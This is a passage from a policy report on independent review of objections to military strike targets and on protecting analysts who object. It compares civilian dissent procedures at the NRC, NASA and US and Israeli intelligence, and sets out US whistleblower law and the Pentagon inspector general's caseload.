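Even with a limit on overrides, an officer who helped to approve the target, or a close colleague, would usually judge the objection. That officer may already have told the commander that the target was sound, and may have a list to fill before the next board meeting. This is the case for an outside reviewer. In the warehouse example, the duty intelligence officer guessed that the people in the queue were workers, and only the major at another headquarters asked for a drone to check.

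Outsiders have drawbacks too. The major had to read the folder from the beginning, knew less about the missile brigade, and would not have to answer for the result. That last drawback is the unity-of-command objection. Several institutions have tried to get an independent view of a dispute without giving an outsider the whole decision, and their experience gives some idea of how long that takes.

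### The nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has two formal procedures for staff who disagree. An employee can file a *non-concurrence* against a draft still under review, or a *differing professional opinion* against a position the agency has already adopted. The agency's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the second procedure step by step.

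The employee normally talks to managers first, then submits a form that explains the disagreement and what could happen if the agency does not change course. Programme staff have ten business days to screen the form, ten more to try for an informal settlement, and another ten to assemble a panel. The panel normally has three members, including one from a list the employee suggests. The chair normally comes from another office and cannot be the employee's supervisor or the supervisor's boss. The panel has 75 business days to report, and a senior manager has 30 more to decide. The whole process should take 135 business days, or a little over six months.

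The panel is independent, but its report does not bind the manager who decides. That manager normally heads the office that issued the disputed position. A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners, who aim to rule within 77 business days. A dispute that used all the allotted time would last nearly eleven months. If an army copied these rules, outsiders would investigate an objection to a target, but the approving chain would still make the first ruling.

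Filing an opinion does not suspend the disputed position either. The employee must keep doing any work that follows from it, although managers can act at once if they see an immediate danger to the public. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded. The reactor's licence let it run for up to 10 days with one generator out of service. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and NRC staff filed differing opinions against the approvals. Under the 135-day goal in the 2023 rules, an opinion filed on the first day of a 62-day permission would be answered about four months after the permission had ended.

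A non-concurrence is closer to a hold, because the draft is not yet in force. Under the 2018 rules, though, a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign the draft before the review was over. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, recommended that the manager first consult the director of the office that ran the procedure. A targeting staff could similarly require an officer to tell the outside reviewer about an override before the strike, when there is time.

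An inspector general's audit from 2000, the *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found that some differing opinions at the agency had gone unresolved for years. Harrison later collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outside groups. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while those who had ruled on objections mostly thought the procedures took too much effort.

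The agency's tracking data confirmed that cases were slow but couldn't be used to test the other complaints, such as a lack of independence. It is therefore hard to tell how often a differing opinion changes a decision. Harrison's interviewees broadly agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to be heard and answered. That may be reason enough at a regulator, but a reviewer who can delay strikes in a war needs to catch some wrong targets to justify the delays.

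In March 2026 the regulator set much shorter goals. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency now aims to settle differing opinions in 11 to 21 business days and non-concurrences in 11 to 15. Non-concurrences had historically taken 59 business days, and two handled in a trial took an average of 7.5. Staff now check whether the agency has already settled the same issue and rank each case by its importance to safety. An outside review by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had also urged ranking cases this way. Reviewers work only on the case until they finish it.

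Two trials are weak evidence about difficult cases, and the changes came amid a government push for faster licensing. But the last change seems especially useful for a targeting staff. NRC reviewers used to handle disputes on top of their normal jobs, so presumably many cases spent much of their time waiting for a reviewer to start on them.

NRC staff also use the two procedures rarely, about ten times a year or less out of thousands of decisions. The earlier calculations assumed 95 disputes a day, which is more than the NRC handles in nine years.

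### NASA's separate technical authority

At NASA, an engineer who thinks a decision is unsafe can register a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, then present them together to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as NASA's head, the administrator. In an urgent case, the two sides can present the dispute orally, alert the level of management above the one hearing it, and do the paperwork afterwards.

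NASA also separates technical authority from authority over programmes, an arrangement Harrison lists among the best practices of other organisations. The agency strengthened this separation after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003. Programme managers control the budget and schedule, while engineering, safety and medical authorities have their own reporting line and funding. A manager must get these authorities' agreement to depart from a technical requirement they own. The engineers can work beside the programme every day without depending on its manager for their next job.

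In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer declined to support the launch of the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam could break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons but decided to launch anyway. The two officials accepted his decision partly because the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* launched in July and the crew returned safely. NASA's most senior people could give this dispute their full attention because they were deciding on one launch, but a commander with dozens of disputed targets could not do the same for each.

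This case is weak evidence of how often dissent at NASA succeeds. According to Harrison, the agency measured its procedure only through questions in staff surveys.

### The intelligence ombudsman

A 2004 law required the Director of National Intelligence to name an analytic ombudsman, whom analysts in the American intelligence agencies can approach about bias, political pressure or poor method. The ombudsman can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but the law gives no power to stop an operation that relies on a disputed report and sets no deadline for an answer.

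In the best-known case, the ombudsman told a Senate committee in January 2021, two months after the US election, that analysts had applied different standards to Russian and Chinese activity around the vote. An ombudsman with months to work could usefully investigate a targeting team that kept reading ambiguous images as military sites, but an analyst worried about one building on tonight's list would need someone who could rule within hours.

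### Dissent in Israeli military intelligence

Israeli military intelligence has a faster route. After failing to foresee the Arab attack of October 1973, it encouraged analysts to write dissenting papers and send them to senior officers. Ynetnews reports that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, has long allowed junior analysts to bypass their immediate commanders and warn senior officials.

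The events before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 show the weakness of this arrangement. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, known publicly as V, emailed the intelligence director of the army's Gaza Division and other senior officers to warn of Hamas's plan. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes the email and a lieutenant colonel's response to V's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Lawfare describes a non-commissioned officer, possibly the same person, who wrote three warnings over six months. It also reports that surveillance soldiers on the border said officers had ignored their concerns.

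These warnings became famous because they were right, and few people hear about the false alarms that officers correctly dismissed. Still, V reached senior officers and got a reply, which is more than the analyst who wrote the 2019 note about Minab apparently did. The reply did not have to include evidence, and nobody had to examine the warning except the group that doubted it.

Some accounts say that Unit 8200's junior analysts lost their access to senior commanders as the use of AI grew. The claim comes from a Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), but other outlets' summaries of it support a weaker claim. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* says the emphasis on technology eroded a "culture of warning" in which low-level analysts could easily brief top commanders.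 Ynetnews reports only that some people worry that reliance on AI may have undermined the practice. Neither summary mentions an order ending the practice, and V's email did get through.

Other changes in the unit may have mattered as much as the software. Misbar (2025), drawing on the same investigation, reports that the unit's leaders cut Arabic-language specialists and removed commanders who resisted AI. One source said 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technical jobs by October 2023, double the share a decade earlier. An analyst with doubts would have had fewer colleagues who could check an Arabic phrase and fewer superiors likely to listen.

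Misbar also reports that an analyst could look up the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. An outside reviewer with only the commanders' information could not judge an objection to the algorithm's work.

### Civilian deadlines beside military ones

The table puts the civilian times on the same scale as American vetting and the illustrative terms set out earlier.

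| Procedure | Time allowed or taken |
|---|---|
| NRC differing opinion, 2023 goal | 135 business days |
| NRC non-concurrence, historical | 59 business days |
| NRC differing opinion, 2026 goal | 11–21 business days |
| Ordinary vetting by US intelligence agencies | 10 working days |
| NRC non-concurrence, average of two trials | 7.5 business days |
| Expedited vetting | 48 hours |
| Outside ruling on a deliberate target, illustrative | 8 hours after escalation |
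| First answer on a dynamic target, illustrative | 10 minutes |

The NRC's two trial reviews would have fitted inside the ten working days that intelligence agencies normally have to vet a target. An outside panel could therefore examine a disputed building in peacetime while ordinary vetting continued, adding little or no delay. Even 21 business days would hardly matter for a site that had been on a list for years, as the school at Minab had.

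The same panel would be too slow once a war starts. Twenty-one business days is about 29 calendar days, most of the 38-day period covered by the White House's count of strikes on Iran. The eight-hour ruling in the illustrative terms is much faster than anything the NRC has tried, but a question about a target is usually narrower than one about a reactor, which may depend on pages of engineering analysis.

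For dynamic targets, only NASA's spoken route and the Israeli practice of going straight to a senior officer are close to fast enough. Both save time by skipping the independent investigation. A senior person hears the argument and decides on the evidence already available.

### A duty reviewer who cannot approve a strike

A reviewer with narrower powers might be able to act in time on more targets. A duty reviewer, on call at all hours, could only suspend a disputed target until the staff answer a stated question, or send the dispute to the commander's superior. If the reviewer did neither, the decision would stay with the approving chain. The reviewer could not order a strike or permanently remove a target from the list.

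This reviewer would decide only whether anyone has answered the objection with evidence that does not depend on the disputed claim, and would not have to decide what a building is. In the warehouse example, the duty officer's remark that the people in the queue may have been workers fails that test, and a reviewer could have seen this within minutes of the analyst's escalation at 10:05. The reviewer could then have suspended the target and asked for daytime footage. The drone would still not have been free until 14:20, so the review would have saved mostly reading time.

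A cautious reviewer who will be blamed for a bombed school but not for a missed depot might suspend nearly every target. Auditors could check for this by measuring how often suspended targets turn out to have been described correctly.

Sending disputes higher also has a limit. If Centcom's commander has delegated approval to a general, the dispute can go to the commander. If the commander approved the target personally, it would have to go to the defense secretary. In the Iran war that was Hegseth, who had written that "speed wins". A secretary could perhaps rule in an evening on one target suspected of being a school, but not on twenty ordinary warehouses.

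### Where the reviewer would sit

For dynamic targets, the best place for a reviewer is the operations centre, where they could follow a strike as it developed and would need no briefing when someone objected. They would still have only perhaps two minutes, a pause that would lose about 6% of launchers on the earlier assumptions. That is enough time for one question, such as whether the vehicle on the screen is the one the software nominated, and possibly a phone call. If no answer came, the authorising officer would decide.

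A reviewer who works every night beside the targeting staff may come to think like them. NASA's arrangement suggests a partial remedy, in which the reviewer sits in the room but another command controls the reviewer's career. Distance is less of a problem for deliberate targets, and a reviewer at another headquarters could cover several campaigns.

An inspector general has more independence than either of these reviewers but works more slowly. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) began its evaluation of the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan in October 2024 and published it 19 months later, on 13 May 2026. That month the office also announced an evaluation of the joint targeting cycle at US Southern Command, which runs operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. The evaluation could reveal weaknesses in how the command chooses targets, but probably not before the command has struck many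 of them.

### What the reviewer would need to see

The reviewer would need the same folder as the analyst, including the source of each claim, and the target database's record of earlier changes and objections. A copy of the commander's briefing slide would not be enough. The reviewer would also need to be able to speak to the objector directly, because a duty officer who passed on the objection could easily weaken it.

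Access to classified material may be harder to arrange. Much of the intelligence behind targets is top secret, and some of it is in compartments open only to named people. Clearing someone for a compartment after a dispute begins would take too long, so the command would have to do it in advance. It could still withhold a few of the most sensitive programmes. Disputes involving those should go to a senior officer who has access and did not approve the target. Lack of access should never count as a finding that the evidence was adequate.

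The software would have to let the reviewer change a target's status without asking the approving chain. Otherwise, the reviewer could only request a suspension, and the officer who received the request might be too busy to act on it.

### Who could do the job after the cuts

The Pentagon had begun to train people for a similar role. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm called for independent red teams to help prevent mistaken target identification, sometimes as a deliberate step in the targeting cycle. The Army reopened a school for red teams, and the first course ran for nearly six weeks in 2023. The Army has since halted funding for the instructors, according to the inspector general's report of May 2026.

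The wider programme stalled after February 2025, when the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The defense secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but many parts of the department acted as if he had. When the inspector general checked in September 2025, the senior committee that oversaw the plan had not met since December 2024. An official at one combatant command said the command had dropped most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

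The Pentagon disputes part of this account. Its policy chief told the inspector general that the centre still had full-time staff and complied with the law requiring it to exist. He also said that the centre and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Joint Staff rejected several of the criticisms, though the inspector general says it supplied no further evidence. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the centre, told The Intercept (2026) that most of the remaining staff's work was "being thrown into the wind".

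Even if the money were restored, finding reviewers would take time. Even before the cuts, 14 parts of the department told the inspector general that they had trouble hiring and training qualified people. Civilian hiring was slow, and the department had no standard way to identify staff with skills in targeting, red teaming or analysis of the civilian environment. The pool of qualified people has probably shrunk since then. Defense One (2026) reports that about 110,000 people left the Pentagon's civilian workforce within a year, a net loss of just over 10%.

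Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. A headquarters with one reviewer for deliberate targets and another for dynamic ones would therefore need ten. The nine people left at the centre by the end of 2025 could not cover both posts even if they stopped all their other work.

Serving officers are the most realistic source of reviewers. A command could borrow people with targeting experience from other headquarters or call up reservists, many of whom already hold clearances. It could also draw on the 212 people who, according to The Intercept, completed the centre's basic course, including some at Central Command and Africa Command. Those graduates would need further training, because a basic course in civilian harm does not teach someone to read a radar image or notice a missing source in a target folder.

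Ten experienced officers are a small number for the American military, but every headquarters wants the same people at the start of a war. A command would have to choose and clear them beforehand, and the commander giving them up would have to accept a weaker targeting staff.

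## Would protection from career penalty hold?

An outside reviewer can rule only on filed objections, and an analyst who expects objecting to hurt their career may keep quiet. The illustrative terms set out earlier include protection from reprisal, and American law already forbids some forms of it. It is much less clear that the law protects an analyst who raises an ordinary doubt about a target, or that help would arrive before the analyst's career suffered.

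### How a penalty reaches an analyst

A superior rarely has to punish anyone openly, because US officers compete for promotion partly on written evaluations, and a polite but lukewarm report can do lasting harm. Air Force Times' *Pentagon recovered millions from contractors using tip line, report shows* (2022) describes an Air Force major who threatened two captains with weak evaluations. Investigators substantiated reprisal in both cases.

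Reassignment is harder to distinguish from normal business, because a headquarters moves people constantly, especially in a war. *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (DoW OIG, 2025), a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, describes an Army Reserve colonel who complained of losing support duties at an Army War College seminar after contacting members of Congress. The inspector general substantiated an allegation in that case. A milder reprisal would be to leave an analyst in her post but drop her from the chat group where the cell discusses the night's targets.

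Losing a clearance is worse, because an intelligence analyst without one can hardly work anywhere in the field. DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) substantiated a complaint that an official at a Navy cyberwarfare unit had retaliated against someone by recommending that they lose their eligibility for access to classified information.

A contractor can be removed from a contract without formal discipline, because the government customer only has to ask the company to send someone else. DoD OIG (2026) lists an investigation into a complaint that a government employee had a company remove a worker from a contract. The worker had made protected disclosures during a Navy investigation of that employee.

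None of these disputes was about a target, but a targeting cell's chief has most of the same means available.

### Which law covers which analyst

Five people at neighbouring desks could fall under five sets of rules. The table simplifies them.

| Analyst | Main law | Does mismanagement count? | Main route for a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service member | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Only if gross | Inspector general, then the service |
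| Civilian at an intelligence agency | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Yes | Inspector general |
| Civilian employed by a military service | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Only if gross | Office of Special Counsel, then an appeals board |
| Contractor at an intelligence agency | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Yes | Inspector general |
| Other defence contractor | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Only if gross and tied to a contract or grant | Inspector general, then a federal court |

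The first of these laws, the Military Whistleblower Protection Act, lets service members send any lawful communication to an inspector general or a member of Congress and forbids reprisal for doing so. It protects a communication to the chain of command only if the service member reasonably believes that it shows one of several listed wrongs, including a violation of law or regulation, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Retaliation can also be a crime under military law, but *Title 10, Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code requires proof that the superior intended to retaliate or to discourage a report.

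A separate statute, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, protects civilian analysts at the four agencies that vote on targets. It covers evaluations, transfers, demotions and any other "significant change in duties, responsibilities, or working conditions". Exclusion from the cell could qualify if the analyst lost real work, but exclusion from one meeting probably would not.

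In 2022 Congress changed this statute in ways that matter for an objection channel. It added supervisors to the people who can receive a protected disclosure, and it provided that a disclosure does not lose protection because the employee made it in the normal course of duty. The military statute has a similar provision on normal duties, so under either statute an analyst can be protected for a disclosure she makes as part of her job.

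Whistleblower protections have covered contractors at intelligence agencies since 2018, according to ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections*. Their employer may not punish them for whistleblowing even if an official asks it to, unless the official has authority to make the request and the request leaves the company no discretion, such as a binding order to remove someone from a contract. The official may still have committed a reprisal by giving that order, but the worker might lose the job in the meantime.

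A companion law, 50 U.S.C. 3341, forbids reprisal through security clearance decisions. Courts offer little help because they have generally declined to review the merits of such decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Neither this law nor the statute for intelligence employees applies if an agency dismisses the employee under certain national-security powers and notifies the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days. The statute for intelligence employees also leaves enforcement to the President, who is commander-in-chief of the campaign in which the objection arose.

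### Is a doubt about a target a protected disclosure?

An objector need not allege a crime or prove anything, but must reasonably believe that what they report is one of the wrongs listed in the law. Targeting the wrong building is not clearly one of them, because an error made in good faith may break no rule. For civilians employed by a military service, the law also does not protect disagreement with lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that voicing it reveals a listed wrong.

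The two objections in the invented case fall on different sides of this line. The warehouse analyst pointed out that the informant's report was past the command's age limit. She could argue that the nomination broke a rule, although an investigator might question whether a command's own age limit is the kind of rule the statutes mean. The second analyst objected because nobody could see what a trailer was carrying. He might cite the duty to verify targets, but his objection, on its face, was only that the evidence was thin. Existing law might well not have protected him when he received the lowest evaluation of his career.

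Danger to public safety looks like a better argument, because a missile aimed at an occupied building is a specific danger. However, neither the military nor the intelligence statute specifies whether the public includes foreign civilians in a war zone. Mismanagement may be the most useful ground for an intelligence employee, because it need not be gross. A command that keeps nominating buildings from records it knows are out of date is arguably mismanaging its work, but relying on a single ambiguous photograph would be a weak example.

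This gives analysts an incentive to describe a factual problem as somebody's misconduct, because that is the surest way to gain protection. Doing so makes the duty officer more defensive and the analyst less welcome. A service member could instead take the doubt to an inspector general, since almost any lawful communication with one is protected, but an inspector general cannot stop that night's strike.

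The Pentagon might be able to reduce the problem by regulation. The intelligence statute separately protects lawful disclosures made while exercising a complaint or appeal right granted by any "law, rule, or regulation", provided the employee does not unlawfully reveal classified information. If a regulation gave analysts a right to file objections, they could argue that the statute protects every proper filing, whatever it alleges. An investigator might reply that Congress meant the provision to cover only workplace grievances. A clause in the defence bill stating that good-faith objections count as protected disclosures would be safer and could cover all five kinds of analyst.

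The regulation should also name the recipients. The intelligence statute lists who may receive a disclosure, and a major at another headquarters may not be on the list. An agency head can designate recipients, so a short order could cover the duty officer and the outside reviewer. Without such an order, an analyst might lose protection by following the channel's escalation procedure.

### What the inspector general's figures show

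The Pentagon inspector general's office closed 11 reprisal investigations between October 2024 and March 2025 and substantiated two (DoD OIG, 2025). Over the following six months, it closed nine and substantiated one, which concerned Honeywell, a contractor, according to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (DoD OIG, 2026). Over the full year, it substantiated three of 20, or 15%. It also closed six cases that year about restriction, meaning that a superior had discouraged a service member from contacting Congress or an inspector general, and substantiated three.

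For the six months to March 2026, DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) counts 15 completed investigations of reprisal, restriction and misconduct by senior officials, compared with 16 in the previous six months. The services' own inspectors general investigate other reprisal complaints, so these figures do not measure reprisal across the armed forces.

The 15% could mean that most accusations are wrong, or that many real reprisals can't be proved. Some people who receive poor evaluations for poor work look for another explanation. But investigators have to establish why a superior acted, and a superior who wrote "lacks judgement" will seldom have written down that he meant the objection. Twenty complaints would produce the same rate if three were real reprisals and all three were proved, or if twelve were real and nine of those could not be proved. The rate also leaves out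 complaints that the office dismissed before a full investigation and people who never complained.

Winning a case does not guarantee action either, because the inspector general only recommends it and the service or agency decides. In the Navy clearance case, the Secretary of the Navy took no action because the complainant had already been made whole and the official had retired. After a finding of restriction in a Georgia National Guard military intelligence battalion, the Army closed the matter without acting against the person responsible. But an Army aviation brigade case resulted in a permanently filed reprimand from a general, which can end an officer's career.

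In the best recent result for a complainant, US Army Cyber Command paid a former civilian employee $238,068 in damages, about $66,000 in legal fees and full back pay. It also removed the record of his dismissal, withdrew his 2019 performance appraisal and gave him a service award. The inspector general published the findings in January 2024, and the Army reported the remedies in February 2025, about five years after the period the appraisal covered.

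The semiannual reports give few figures on how long investigations take. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that military reprisal investigations had taken an average of 526 days, nearly three times the 180-day requirement. A newer case, though not about reprisal, suggests that serious inquiries are still slow. The inspector general opened a misconduct investigation of an Army major general in June 2024 and published the report in March 2026. At that pace, an analyst punished in the first week of the Iran war would have had to wait for redress until long after the campaign.

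### Changes to the inspector general system

Leadership of the Pentagon inspector general's office has itself been unstable. By October 2025, President Trump had fired at least 17 inspectors general across the government, according to Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025). Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, was one of them. An acting head ran the office until Platte Moring took over.

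On 30 September 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a faster and stricter complaints process. MeriTalk's *Hegseth orders IG overhaul, sparks oversight alarm* reports that offices must assess whether a complaint is credible within seven days and dismiss it if not. They must also dismiss complaints that come more than a year after the alleged incident or lack new evidence. ABC Audio's *What Hegseth’s policy memos say about hazing, harassment in the military* (2025) gives the time for assessing credibility as seven business days and notes that the inspector general was then investigating Hegseth's own handling of classified material.

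Accounts differ on how far the memo would limit anonymity. The Associated Press reported, in Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog, advocates say that will*, that the memo would make the inspector general identify everyone who complained. The passage quoted in Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) is narrower, calling for procedures to "identify and manage" people who file several complaints that are frivolous, knowingly false or without credible evidence. Hegseth has defined credible evidence as "attributable or corroborated information", and former military lawyers told Task & Purpose that this could hamper inquiries that begin with an anonymous report. The investigation of the major general began with three anonymous complaints.

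There is a case for the changes. Some current and former officials told Reuters that people do use complaints to settle scores. Faith Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Nextgov that a credibility assessment and regular updates could help, though she objected to the memo's assumption that complaints are false or malicious. Quick decisions would also help an analyst waiting to have a wrongful evaluation removed from her file.

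The seven-day test is a particular problem for analysts. Their best evidence may be in a classified target folder that they can't open if they have just lost access to the cell. The objection system could solve this by sending the investigator a sealed copy of every objection and reply, so that the complainant only had to give a target number and a date. An analyst might also have to complain three times about one dispute, first over an evaluation, then a transfer, then a clearance, and a hurried office could mistake the analyst for a nuisance.

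### Bills to protect AI whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the main federal bill on the subject, would not fill these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, mainly for employees of AI companies. As introduced, it would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law involving AI, or failures to respond to serious dangers from AI. They would complain to the Labor Department and could later go to court.

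The bill might protect a software company's engineer who works beside a targeting cell and reports that a model keeps misreading old records. It does not mention service members or amend the military whistleblower law, and its definition of an employer fits a business better than it fits a combatant command. California's 2025 law on frontier AI likewise protects certain employees of AI developers. A sergeant and an engineer who report the same software fault could therefore have quite different protection.

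### A duty to record doubts

Protection would depend less on investigators if it took effect before a penalty was imposed or made it harder to single out an analyst for one. One option is to require every analyst who handles a target folder to record its weakest piece of evidence or most plausible innocent explanation. American intelligence standards already require analysts to explain uncertainty and consider alternatives, so a superior could hardly call such an entry disloyal, and an analyst who left it out would be neglecting her job.

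At one minute each, the entries for 1,000 nominations would take about 17 staff-hours, which is manageable. But analysts would soon learn a few safe phrases, such as "imagery could be clearer", and a serious doubt about a school would be hard to find among hundreds of those. Not every entry could start a hold, so an analyst would still have to mark the few doubts she considered serious enough for a formal objection, and that would again expose her to a career penalty.

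Commanders could also use the duty against analysts. After a mistaken strike, a commander might blame whoever had failed to record the right doubt, and analysts would protect themselves by listing every doubt they could think of. They would feel less pressure to do this if a rule barred investigators from treating a missed doubt as misconduct unless the analyst had deliberately hidden something.

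### Objections by role

The log could instead show "imagery analyst, night shift", while an office outside the command keeps the name. That office could then act against someone who flooded the system with false objections. The outside reviewer could contact the objector through that office without telling the cell's chief.

This kind of anonymity is hard to keep in a team of five. If two people worked that night and only one reads radar images, everyone knows who objected. The content of an objection can also identify the analyst. In the warehouse case, colleagues would probably have known which analyst was familiar with civilian hauliers. A superior who was unsure might mark down both people on the shift.

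If the work were pooled so that 60 analysts at three headquarters could open the same folders, an objector's role would reveal much less about who they were. But more people would need access to sensitive intelligence, and some would know little about the region. Another approach is to make objecting one person's job on each shift. Colleagues would pass doubts to her privately, and she would file them as part of her duties. A chief could still tire of her, so the post should rotate. It should not always go to the most junior analyst, whose objections would be the easiest to ignore.

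### Outside evaluators and the burden of proof

Moving evaluations out of the cell would take away the chief's easiest way to penalize an analyst for objecting. An officer in another command could write the report using samples of the analyst's work, including objections and their eventual results. But that officer would not see how the analyst behaved on night shifts, and would naturally ask the chief, whose low opinion could then influence the report through an unrecorded phone call. The chief would also still control shifts, tasks and invitations. Outside evaluation suits civilians and long-serving staff better than a reservist who joins the cell for six weeks, because nobody elsewhere may know the reservist well enough to assess them.

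Reversing the burden of proof addresses the problem that a superior can always find another reason for a penalty. Civil-service law already partly reverses it. The employee must first show that a disclosure contributed to the penalty, and suspicious timing can be enough. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Under the intelligence statute, the President must follow those procedures as far as possible. The illustrative terms would go further by requiring an investigation of any penalty within a year of an objection and delaying the penalty until the investigation is decided.

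In a large campaign, this protection could cover almost every analyst. At 95 objections a day, a 38-day war would produce 3,610. If 200 analysts shared the work, each would file about 18, and someone would have to investigate every poor evaluation or unwelcome transfer they received in the following year. If one analyst in ten received one, the 20 resulting cases would equal the number of reprisal investigations that the Pentagon inspector general's own office closed in the year to September 2025.

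If cases were settled in the proposed sixty days, only three or four would be open at a time, on average. If they took 526 days, as auditors found in 2015, the average would eventually rise to about 29, assuming cases kept arriving at the same rate. Officers who deserved their poor evaluations would keep clean files while their cases were open. A quick first check could settle the easy cases by comparing the new evaluation with earlier ones and seeing whether the superior had documented the problem before the objection. Some superiors would respond by documenting minor faults in everyone, and others could wait until the thirteenth month to give a poor evaluation.
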